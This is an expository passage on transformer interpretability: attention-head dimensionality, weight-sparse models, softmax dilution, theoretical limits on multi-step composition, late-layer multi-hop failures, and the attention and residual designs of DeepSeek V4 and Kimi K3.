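### How many dimensions a behavior needs

The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can pass on. The skip-trigram "keep … in mind" could need only one direction for "keep" and one for "mind". General copying needs many, because the head has to preserve the differences between thousands of tokens.

Attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa give each unit only one output direction. They can separate unrelated behaviors in a polysemantic head and combine a behavior spread across several heads if its output lies along one direction. But they split copying into many pieces. Applied to Pythia-160M, Lorsa produced separate units for induction on "ve", on last names, on abbreviations and on Italian words. Luger and colleagues point out that it might be better to describe such a group as one behavior with many dimensions.

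Suppose a head copies any of 1,000 names using 20 dimensions. A single unit that moves 20 dimensions could describe this copying with one rule. Units limited to one dimension could split the copying into 20 arbitrary directions or into hundreds of groups of similar names. Either split might predict the output accurately, but neither would show that the model treats all the names the same way.

Researchers can't simply give every unit the same larger number of dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features that relied on the same heads, because each group might be one larger behavior. The groups' sizes varied smoothly from small to large, whereas two kinds of behavior, such as skip-trigrams and copying, should have produced two typical sizes. The result was the same with features from two layers. This is only indirect evidence, because features can use the same heads and still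 belong to different behaviors.

The researchers' first attempt was more flexible. They trained an attention layer with many heads to imitate the original layer, and penalised the complexity of each head's QK and OV circuits together. In theory, this penalty separates independent skip-trigrams into different heads but keeps induction in one head with many dimensions. Some of the resulting heads performed specific skip-trigrams or what looked like induction, but the results were always messy. The researchers blamed training difficulties and moved on to simpler experiments, though they think the approach could probably work.

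A head may also need many dimensions to select which tokens it attends to. When He and colleagues gave Lorsa's QK circuits fewer than the 64 dimensions of Pythia-160M's original heads, performance dropped sharply, even though the total parameter count stayed the same. Yet Franco and colleagues found in the same model that one to four singular vectors were usually enough to account for a head's relative attention to a token. These results are consistent because matching "Aunt" with "the previous token was Aunt" may take one pair of directions, while a head that does this for any token needs many pairs. A few directions can therefore explain a head's attention in one example even if its general behavior depends on many.

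Luger and colleagues hope that most behaviors need only two to six dimensions, since researchers have interpreted features in that range before. But some behaviors may need nearly as many dimensions as a whole head. The answer-selection head might be an example, since it seems to do one job with many features. In that case, researchers could find the right unit and still not know how to describe it. Luger and colleagues recommend testing the existing methods on a few early-layer heads whose behavior is already clear.

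### Training models to be easier to read

Another approach is to train a model whose parts are simpler from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron or head could then use only a few entries of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many entries.

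The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts that could perform it with every other part fixed at its average value. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

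The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The head uses only one dimension for matching and one for copying, so the useful unit here is much smaller than a head. Other tasks required more complex circuits. For example, to track whether a variable held a set or a string, the model used two heads with a total of four dimensions for matching and three for copying.

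In another circuit, which detects whether a list is nested, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting errors on new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than a small circuit alone.

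The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and better predictions, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models that can compete with the most capable ones. Even in these small models, circuits for harder tasks contained parts with several functions.

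Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with learned maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These results show that the two models' signals can correspond, but not that the ordinary model uses the same circuit.

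Simple circuits may also misrepresent the sparse models. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Jacob Drori, 2026) reproduces the main results on language tasks such as matching a pronoun to a name, but argues that the procedure for isolating circuits doesn't recover the model's true computation. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit badly damaged performance on its task. But they acknowledge that replacing everything outside a circuit with averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

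Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights from several models without choosing a task in advance. They had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed only if keeping the weight just where the rule applied preserved most of the weight's effect, and keeping it only elsewhere preserved little. They found reliable rules for 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones. Sparse training helped, but most of the weights still had no reliable short description. The study sampled only MLP weights, so it doesn't show whether attention weights are equally interpretable.

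Researchers can also make only the attention layers sparser, after a model's normal training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that, in both GPT-2 and the open model OLMo, this reduced the number of heads needed to explain 90 per cent of the model's behavior on a copying task. In the sparse version of GPT-2, attention to the first token fell to almost zero from layer 5 onwards. But the extra training may have moved the copying into fewer heads, so the simpler circuit may not show how the original model copied text.

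## What stacked attention cannot combine reliably

The sparse models of Gao and colleagues failed to close long nested lists because a head that averages over more tokens produces a weaker signal. A head that tries to read just one token has a similar problem, since softmax gives every other token some weight too. Suppose one token scores 10 higher than all the others, which have equal scores. Among n tokens, its weight is

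a = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

If one token's attention score is 10 higher than every other token's, softmax gives it e¹⁰, or about 22,026, times the weight of each other token. It then gets 96 per cent of the attention among 1,000 tokens, half among 22,000 and 2 per cent among a million. To keep 96 per cent among a million, its lead would have to grow from 10 to about 17.

### Attention spreads out in long texts

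Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that a trained model can't keep increasing the lead of a head's highest score over the others as the text gets longer. If all of a head's scores for a text of n tokens lie within a range of width δ, no token's weight can exceed e^δ/n. The width has a limit that doesn't depend on the text's length, because the tokens come from a finite vocabulary, MLP layers turn bounded inputs into bounded outputs, and attention only averages values, so its output stays within their range. Every softmax head that reads the whole text must therefore eventually spread its attention as the text gets longer.

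The theorem doesn't specify how long a text must be before this happens. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the width averaged 5.8 across the heads of Gemma 7B and reached 32.7 in the widest. A head with the average width could give a single token at most 8 per cent of its attention in that file. The widest head could still give one token half of its attention in a text of 100 trillion tokens. Both figures assume the best case, in which every other token has the lowest possible score.

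Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6 per cent on sets of 16 to 53.8 per cent on sets of 1,024 and 12.4 per cent on sets of 16,384, as its attention became nearly uniform. Accuracy also fell because the wrong item sometimes had the highest score in large sets. Sharpening the softmax whenever attention was too spread out raised accuracy on sets of 1,024 only to 57.7 per cent.

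Some designs avoid the theorem's assumptions. A head limited to a window of recent tokens attends to at most a fixed number of them. ALiBi lowers scores without limit as distance grows, so nearby tokens keep their share of attention but distant ones don't. Another method multiplies every score by the logarithm of n, which widens the range of scores as the text grows. Rotary encoding doesn't help, because rotating queries and keys doesn't change their lengths, so the upper bound on their dot product stays the same.

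The limit applies to current models wherever they use ordinary softmax attention over the whole text. When the researchers asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of longer and longer lists, its first-layer attention spread out. But they measured only two Gemma models from 2024, so their results don't show how often spreading causes errors in newer models.

### Recall depends on where a fact is

Longer texts reduce every token's possible share of attention in the same way, so dilution alone doesn't explain why models find facts in some places more easily than in others. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found a U-shaped pattern in which models recall facts well from the start and end of the context but poorly from the middle. Later studies found the same pattern when a model had to combine several facts, and a larger drop in languages other than English. In large models reading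 natural text, recall is usually better near the end than near the start.

No theorem implies this pattern. It may result from the effects of rotary encoding and the causal mask on nearby and early tokens, together with the positional mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found to be imprecise in the middle of long lists.

Better scores on long texts don't necessarily mean that a model recalls facts more evenly across the text. On RULER, a set of retrieval tests, Qiu and colleagues' gated model scored 58.8 with 128,000 tokens of context, compared with 31.7 for the same model without gates. Both models were tested on texts longer than those they were trained on. A single score doesn't show where in the text the missed facts were.

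To measure the imbalance, Rizwan and colleagues subtract recall in the first quarter of the context from recall in the last quarter. A model that finds 60 per cent of early facts and 90 per cent of late ones has a gap of 30 points. They treat a gap near zero as a sign of even recall across the context, but recall at each depth is more informative, because a model with 90 per cent recall at both ends and 40 per cent in the middle would also have a gap of zero.

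In their million-parameter models, this gap and attention to the first token changed independently, so removing attention sinks may not fix uneven recall, at least in models this small. Strong models now find a single planted fact so reliably that this test barely distinguishes between them, though harder tests still do. Kimi K3's developers published benchmark scores for the model, which accepts a million tokens, but not the measurements of attention and recall by position that Rizwan and colleagues propose.

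### Two lookups in one layer

One attention layer can have trouble combining two facts, even in a short text. Suppose a prompt lists everyone's mother ("the mother of John is Helen"), then everyone's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), and asks for the profession of John's mother. A head reading from "John" can retrieve "Helen". But every head in the layer computes its query before any has retrieved "Helen", so none can query specifically for Helen's profession. The layer would have to retrieve information about everyone's profession at once.

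Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove that a layer can't always answer such questions correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

n is the number of people (and of possible mothers and professions), H is the number of heads, d is the number of entries in each head's output and p is the number of bits per entry. With 12 heads of 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits. The right side exceeds this when n is above about 1,200. With 2,000 people, the theorem implies that the layer gets at least 14 per cent of questions wrong, averaged over random assignments of mothers and professions.

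In the proof, one person knows all the professions and another has to give the answer. A head's output is a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the unnormalised weights, so the first person only has to send d numbers for the professions' contribution to the numerator and one for their contribution to the denominator. With H heads and p bits per number, the message is H(d + 1)p bits long. There are nⁿ ways to assign n professions to n people, so distinguishing them all takes n log₂ n bits. If the message is shorter than that, two different assignments must produce the same message, and the answer will be wrong for at least one of them on some question.

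This theorem covers one idealised layer, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer holds with more layers. A second layer can use "Helen", which the first layer found, in its query. The bound helps explain why models need this mechanism, called query composition. Language models have dozens of layers, so the bound doesn't show that they fail at two-step questions.

The problem returns when more functions must be composed. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) treats each attention layer as one round of messages between parts of the text, and the MLP layers as local computation between rounds. It proves that composing L functions in a particular sequence is hard for a decoder with L layers.

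*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves a related limit on how much information can pass between the two halves of a text in idealised transformers that meet certain conditions on how they use position. For a text of 2N tokens, C log N bits about the first half are enough to compute everything the model does with the second half, where C depends on the model but not on N. Checking whether the two halves are identical requires far more information, so none of these models can do it correctly at every length.

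### Fixed depth, added layers and written steps

A model with a fixed number of layers can only perform a fixed number of attention steps in sequence, however long its input. Peng and colleagues recount Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that, if the precision of such a transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, it can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can compute these functions using simple gates, some of which check whether at least a set number of their inputs are on, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length.

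Peng and colleagues give a simpler argument for a weaker limit. A program can calculate a transformer's output by recomputing earlier vectors whenever it needs them instead of storing them all, so the memory it needs grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Computer scientists widely believe, but haven't proved, that no program with so little memory can always determine whether a chain of allowed steps leads from one state to another. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can do this for prompts of every length. The argument doesn't establish a length at which a real model must fail. It also leaves open whether transformers can handle chains whose length grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length.

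Each added layer can double the length of the chain a model can follow. Suppose a genealogy lists each person after their father, and the vector at each entry already contains the father's name. In one layer, the entry for Jacob can copy the name of Jacob's grandfather, Abraham, from the entry for Isaac. In the next, each person's entry can read the grandfather's entry and copy the name of an ancestor four generations back. Six layers could therefore cover 64 generations. This works only if ancestors come first in the text, because the causal mask prevents an entry from reading later ones. The example also shows only what a model could do with suitable weights, not what training produces. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve problems of this kind.

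A model can also add steps by writing out its reasoning. When it writes "John's mother is Helen", "Helen" becomes a new token and passes through every layer, starting from the first. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the input length, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. But Peng and colleagues prove that for a long chain of compositions, the number of written tokens a single layer needs grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)), so multiplying n by 100 multiplies this minimum by ten.

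These limits still apply to each forward pass of a current model with fixed depth, but not in the same way to a complete answer, because a model that writes out its reasoning can make as many passes as its context allows. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) calls a shortage of layers "under-reaching", which is a separate problem from over-squashing and rank collapse.

### When the first answer comes too late

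A model may have enough layers for two lookups but store the facts in the wrong ones. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to retrieve John Lennon from its weights, then Yoko Ono. If only the early layers can retrieve Lennon's wife, the model may identify Lennon too late to use them.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied this in six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They removed questions that a model could still answer when either "Imagine" or "the performer of" was deleted, since the model might be associating the song directly with Ono. To find when each name became available, they inserted vectors from the question into another prompt that made the model describe the person or thing each vector represented.

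In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, the intermediate name, such as Lennon for "the performer of Imagine", first appeared at the end of the phrase describing it. This happened in layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and in layer 11.9 when it failed. The final answer appeared later, at the last token of the prompt. The intermediate name appeared later in failures in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

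In their main test, which they call back-patching, the researchers recorded the vector at one position in a later layer, reran the same prompt and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer, so that the early layers could process it. Among failures where the model could recall both facts separately, back-patching could correct 32 to 66 per cent, depending on the model and position.

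However, a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so these rates measure what back-patching could achieve if someone always knew which pair to use. They also don't prove that missing knowledge in the later layers caused the errors, because the inserted vector gets more processing of every kind, which could help for other reasons.

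*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation more directly by training small models from scratch. An eight-layer model learned 40,000 invented facts and saw examples of two-step questions that used 95 per cent of them. It learned to answer new two-step questions when the second fact came from this group, even if it had seen the first fact only by itself. It almost always failed when it had seen the second fact only by itself.

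The likely reason is that the lower layers can answer a single-fact question alone, so the upper layers never have to learn the fact. For such questions, a linear map could predict the final vector from the layer 5 vector almost perfectly. The map was much less accurate for two-step questions, where the upper layers still had to perform the second lookup.

Zhang and colleagues then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the model ran the same four layers twice. Accuracy rose to 97 per cent when only the second fact had never appeared in a two-step question, and to 84 per cent when neither had. On natural-language questions, the figures were 79 and 66 per cent. Since the model still ran eight layers in total, the improvement didn't come from extra depth. This is strong evidence for the explanation in small models, but many facts may appear in more varied contexts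 in the training data of large models.

Intermediate and final answers don't always become readable in order when the chain is longer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with two to four steps in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. On four-step questions that Llama answered correctly, on average the final answer first became readable at the last token in layer 4.2, before the first intermediate name became readable at the subject in layer 5.6. They found no such reversal on two-step questions, so their results are compatible with those of Biran and colleagues. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention layers select among them. An early answer could also come from a direct association between the subject and the answer, and the model doesn't necessarily use every name that is readable.

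Associations learned in training can make scores on two-step questions misleading. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because the country often appeared with her name in its training data. They therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

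*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments that trained models on invented facts. Without written reasoning, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The failures therefore can't be due to a complete inability to perform two lookups in one pass, and how the model learned each fact also matters.

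More recent models do better but still make many mistakes when they have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Claude Opus 4 answered 31 per cent of two-step and 7 per cent of three-step questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 and 34 per cent. Newer models may score higher. Written reasoning avoids the problem of finding an intermediate answer only in the late layers, because once a model has written "86", Tesla's age at death, its early layers can use the number to recall "radon".

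## Newer attention designs and what carries over to them

Most of the circuits described so far come from models in which every layer applies softmax attention and adds its output to a single residual stream. Several large open-weight models from 2026, including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, change one or both of these features in different ways, mainly to save memory and computation. An ordinary model stores a key and a value for every token in every head, in a KV cache. It compares each new token with all the stored keys, which takes a lot of computation when there are a million tokens.

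| | Standard design | DeepSeek V4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Softmax over all earlier tokens | Softmax over compressed groups of tokens | Linear attention in 69 layers, softmax in 24 |
| Access to old text | One entry per token | One entry per group | A fixed-size state in linear layers, one entry per token in the others |
| Residual path | One running sum | Parallel streams that mix | A weighted sum over blocks of layers |

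Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's total size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The Kimi model card confirms the layer counts.

### Selecting and compressing tokens

DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two kinds of attention layer, both of which merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens. Compressed sparse attention (CSA) uses learned weights to pool every four tokens into one entry, as Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains. It attends only to the entries that a selection step ranks highest, plus a small window of recent uncompressed tokens. Heavily compressed attention (HCA) pools 128 tokens into each entry, according to the online glossary *DeepSeek V4*, and skips the selection step. A text of a million tokens therefore produces 250,000 compressed entries in a CSA layer and about 7,800 in an HCA layer. DeepSeek estimates that, at that length,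 V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much computation per new token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much KV cache.

Selection adds a step to any explanation of why a head read something. If Tᵢ is the set of entries selected for position i, the attention weight is

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), summed over m in Tᵢ

for entries in Tᵢ and exactly zero for all others. QK attribution can explain why one selected entry scored higher than another, but it can't explain why an entry was missing from Tᵢ. Activation patching still works, though a small change to the residual stream can now move an entry into or out of the set and change its weight abruptly.

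Selection also limits how thinly attention can spread. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps K3's linear layers but restricts the other 24 layers to at most 2,048 selected positions per query. If one selected token scores 10 higher than all the others, it gets at least 91 per cent of the attention at any text length, compared with 2 per cent in a plain softmax over a million tokens. But the selection step must first find that token among the million.

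Compression makes the token a less natural unit of analysis. An induction head normally matches a mark at "Sally" and copies the value from the same position. If one entry represents "loved visiting Aunt Sally", the head can still match the entry, but it copies a blend of four values. The learned pooling might give "Sally" more weight, or later layers might recover it from the blend. Raschka notes that the savings involve a tradeoff because V4 represents older text in compressed form. Literal copying should therefore be easier from the recent window than from distant text, though this is a prediction from the design.

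### Latent keys and values

K3's 24 global layers use multi-head latent attention, the DeepSeek-V2 design in which all heads in a layer build their keys and values from one short shared vector. Leaving aside normalisation, the shared vector is cⱼ = xⱼW_D, and a head's value is vⱼ = cⱼW_UV. The head's OV matrix becomes

W_OV = W_D W_UV W_O

Every head still has an OV matrix, so the earlier methods for studying copying apply, but all heads in a layer now share W_D. In the 114-million-parameter model of S and colleagues, W_D compresses 512 dimensions to 128, so at least 384 independent directions of the residual stream can't affect any head's value. In a standard layer with eight heads of 64 dimensions, at least 448 directions can't affect a given head's value, but the heads together can read all 512. Sharing W_D also makes value composition quicker to check, because the product of an earlier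 head's output matrix and W_D can rule out composition with every head in the layer at once.

S and colleagues argue that the shared vector has more capacity than it needs, because on average 59 of its 128 dimensions account for 99 per cent of the compression matrix's squared singular values. This measure may underestimate how much of that capacity the model uses, because Franco and colleagues found that in ordinary attention heads, some of the smallest singular values often made the largest contributions to attention.

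### Linear attention

In linear attention, a head doesn't store a separate key and value for each token. It keeps one table of numbers, called its state, and updates it at every token:

Sₜ = Diag(aₜ)Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

Here kₜ and vₜ are the token's key and value as column vectors, and kₜvₜᵀ is a table of every key entry multiplied by every value entry. The vector aₜ holds decay factors of at most 1, which the layer computes from its input. Diag(aₜ) multiplies each row of the old state by its own factor. Rizwan and colleagues use this update rule in their small models. To read the state, the head multiplies its transpose by the query qₜ, which gives Sₜᵀqₜ, and then applies an output gate.

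Applying the rule twice gives

Sₜ = kₜvₜᵀ + Diag(aₜ)kₜ₋₁vₜ₋₁ᵀ + Diag(aₜ)Diag(aₜ₋₁)Sₜ₋₂

and therefore the output is

Sₜᵀqₜ = (qₜ · kₜ)vₜ + (qₜ · Diag(aₜ)kₜ₋₁)vₜ₋₁ + the contribution of Sₜ₋₂

The numbers in brackets play the role of attention weights. For any earlier token j, the weight is

wₜⱼ = Σₙ qₜₙ kⱼₙ (aⱼ₊₁,ₙ × … × aₜₙ)

Suppose a query and a key each have two entries, all equal to 1, and the decay factors are 0.9 and 0.5 at every step. The weight is 2 for the current token and about 0.35 for a token ten steps back. Almost all of that 0.35 comes from the entry with the 0.9 decay factor.

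Without a softmax, these weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one. A head can write almost nothing without sending its attention to a sink, and a high weight on one token doesn't force down the weights on others. QK attribution also becomes simpler, because the contributions of the feature pairs add up to the weight itself and not just to a pre-softmax score. But while the effect of rotary encoding depends only on the distance between two tokens, the decay factors depend on all the text between them, so the same pair of features can have different weights in two passages even at the same distance.

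The main loss is that the head can't return to an individual token. K3's state holds 128 by 128 numbers per head, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. A standard 128-dimensional head would fill that much storage with the keys and values of 64 tokens, while K3's state has to cover a million tokens.

At most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another in this space, so with more tokens than that, a query for one token's value also retrieves parts of others. Suppose 1,000 tokens have random keys of length 1 and unrelated values of equal length, with no decay. A query that exactly matches one key returns the right value plus an error about 2.8 times as long. Decay reduces this interference by removing old content, including content that may still be useful. With a decay factor of 0.999 per token, 37 per cent of a token's contribution remains after 1,000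 tokens and almost none after 10,000.

K3's version, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), uses its limited space better by correcting the state instead of only adding to it. In the notation above, the update that *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives is

Sₜ = Diag(aₜ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − v̄ₜ)ᵀ, with v̄ₜ = (Diag(aₜ)Sₜ₋₁)ᵀkₜ

The vector v̄ₜ is what the decayed state already returns for the new key, and βₜ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a story puts beer and later tea in Bob's cup, and both drinks are stored under the same key of length 1. With βₜ = 0.9, the state then returns nine-tenths of "tea" and one-tenth of what was left of "beer". The simpler rule would return "tea" plus all of what was left of "beer".

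The correction makes the weights harder to interpret, because a later token with a similar key can overwrite part of what an earlier token stored. Explaining why "beer" had little influence may require examining "tea", even though the two tokens don't compete in a softmax. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the decay and key stay fixed, and the decay factors and βₜ lie strictly between 0 and 1, every eigenvalue of the matrix that multiplies the old state also lies between 0 and 1. Stored content then fades along each eigenvector without changing sign or oscillating.

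In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, Singh (2026) distinguishes softmax weights, which researchers can inspect directly, from influence that passes through a recurrent state. Researchers can still calculate that influence, wₜⱼ, afterwards from recorded keys, queries and decay factors, with extra terms for KDA's corrections.

### Mixing across depth

DeepSeek V4 replaces the single residual stream with several parallel ones, joined by what DeepSeek calls manifold-constrained hyper-connections. If X is a table with one row per stream, layer l computes

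Xₗ₊₁ = BₗXₗ + CₗFₗ(AₗXₗ)

Aₗ blends the streams into the layer's input, Cₗ distributes the output among them, and Bₗ mixes the streams. The model calculates all three separately at each position. DeepSeek found that an unconstrained version often made training unstable, so it requires Bₗ to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to sum to one. An iterative procedure approximately enforces these constraints.

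Much of the additive account survives these changes. Because the columns of Bₗ sum to one, adding up all the streams still gives a running sum, with each layer's output scaled by the total of Cₗ. A later layer m receives the output of layer l with strength

AₘBₘ₋₁ … Bₗ₊₁Cₗ

which is a single number. The product of an earlier head's output matrix with a later head's input matrix therefore still describes their connection, up to this factor. In a standard stream the factor is always 1. In V4 it varies from token to token but can't be negative, so the mixing can strengthen or weaken a connection but not reverse it.

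Kimi K3 instead uses attention residuals, which apply a softmax over depth. *Attention Residuals*, by jiufeng, explains that each layer has one learned query vector, which it uses to weight the outputs of earlier blocks of layers at the same position. According to SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the model has eight blocks of 12 layers, though the last must be shorter because there are only 93 layers. Within a block, layer outputs add up normally. Raschka writes that, according to Moonshot's report, the method improves results slightly but consistently and adds about 4 per cent to training cost.

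These depth weights change what a later head can read, although they don't move information between tokens. Suppose a head in the first block adds 5 along a feature direction. In a standard stream, the 5 remains until something cancels it. In K3, a layer that gives the first block's output a weight of 0.02 receives only 0.1, and another layer may receive far more. A component's contribution to a logit therefore depends on both what it wrote and the depth weights. Researchers can freeze these weights to recover an exact sum of contributions, as they do with attention weights, but they must still explain the weights separately. Ablating one component can also change the weight on its block, which rescales the contributions of all the others.

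*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) proposes a variant closer to the standard design. The original method restarts the running sum at each block boundary. The variant keeps the ordinary sum throughout and adds to it a weighted combination of earlier changes, so every layer keeps its direct additive route.

### Where familiar heads could appear in Kimi K3

According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, K3's global layers are every fourth layer from 4 to 92, plus layer 93. None of the 93 layers uses position encoding. Token order enters through KDA, because earlier content has decayed for longer, and the causal mask can also supply some position information. The lack of position encoding simplifies QK attribution in the global layers, because each pair of features has the same weight at every distance. Any preference for the previous token has to come from information already in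 the vectors, where a sparse autoencoder might detect it.

KDA may also change how induction starts. The diagram in Kimi's launch post (2026) shows convolutions on the paths that produce KDA's queries, keys and values. Such a convolution blends each token's vector with those of the tokens just before it, much like the blended keys in Olsson and colleagues' altered one-layer models. A single KDA layer might therefore perform induction on recent text. Global layers, the first of which is the fourth layer, seem likelier to perform induction on a phrase that last occurred 100,000 tokens earlier, because they keep a separate entry for every token.

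Moonshot has published K3's weights, so researchers with enough hardware can check this by running the model on repeated random tokens and comparing the reconstructed attention weights in the KDA layers with the softmax attention weights in the global layers. They would then need to ablate the candidate heads to test whether the model depends on them.

### Evidence from trained models

S and colleagues looked for induction heads in their latent-attention model and detected five among its 192 heads, all in layer 12 of 24. They contrast this with standard models, where induction heads occur in several layers, and suggest that the shared compression makes it efficient for these heads to be in one layer. But each layer has its own compression matrix, so sharing within layer 12 doesn't explain why layer 13 had none. GPT-2 small has no such compression, yet its induction heads for the "Alice and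 Bob" task are also concentrated in only two layers.

The five heads are weak examples too. Their scores, which measure attention to tokens that followed an earlier match, ranged from 0.19 to 0.25, while the best previous-token heads scored 0.95 to 0.97. The researchers measured them on short children's stories, where a head can attend to a repeated name for many reasons. They didn't test whether the heads copy the tokens they attend to or whether removing the heads hurts the model's performance.

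Probes of the compressed vector suggest a constraint on copying. In layer 12, a linear probe identified the current token with 73 per cent accuracy from the compressed vector, compared with 97 per cent from the full stream. In layer 20, accuracy from the compressed vector was about 35 per cent of that from the stream. If heads recover token identity no better than the probes do, late layers should be worse at copying exact words than at passing on other information, such as whether a token names a character. A probe for characters was almost as accurate on the compressed vector as on the full stream at every layer tested. That doesn't show binding, though, since a head can identify Bob as a character without information about which drink is his.

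Rizwan and colleagues built a pair of million-parameter models that combine linear and softmax attention in K3's pattern of three linear layers followed by one gated global layer. Their measurements of attention sinks and recall can reveal a retrieval problem but don't identify the heads responsible. Their linear layers use the simple update without KDA's correction, so the small models may forget differently from K3. They have set pass thresholds in advance for the same measurements on K3's released weights. It isn't yet clear whether the gates in K3's global layers remove attention sinks.

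Neither study shows whether induction, retrieval or binding heads reappear in K3 or DeepSeek V4, or in which layers. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, points out that two other recent models, Qwen3-Next and MiniMax M1, use similar hybrids, so the same question applies to them.

### Models with undisclosed designs

Developers of closed models mostly don't publish architectural details. In *DeepSeek V4 architecture deep dive*, boringbot writes that no closed model currently matches V4's openness about its architecture. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists the attention layout of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as undisclosed after its preview in July 2026.

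Outsiders can test how well a closed model recalls facts from different parts of a text, but the results don't show why it misses one. The fact might have faded from a fixed-size state, been left out by a selection step, or received too little weight in ordinary softmax attention. Anthropic's researchers can trace circuits in Claude because they have its weights and activations. Others can look for similar circuits in open models, but they can't assume that the newest closed models still use the same attention layers.
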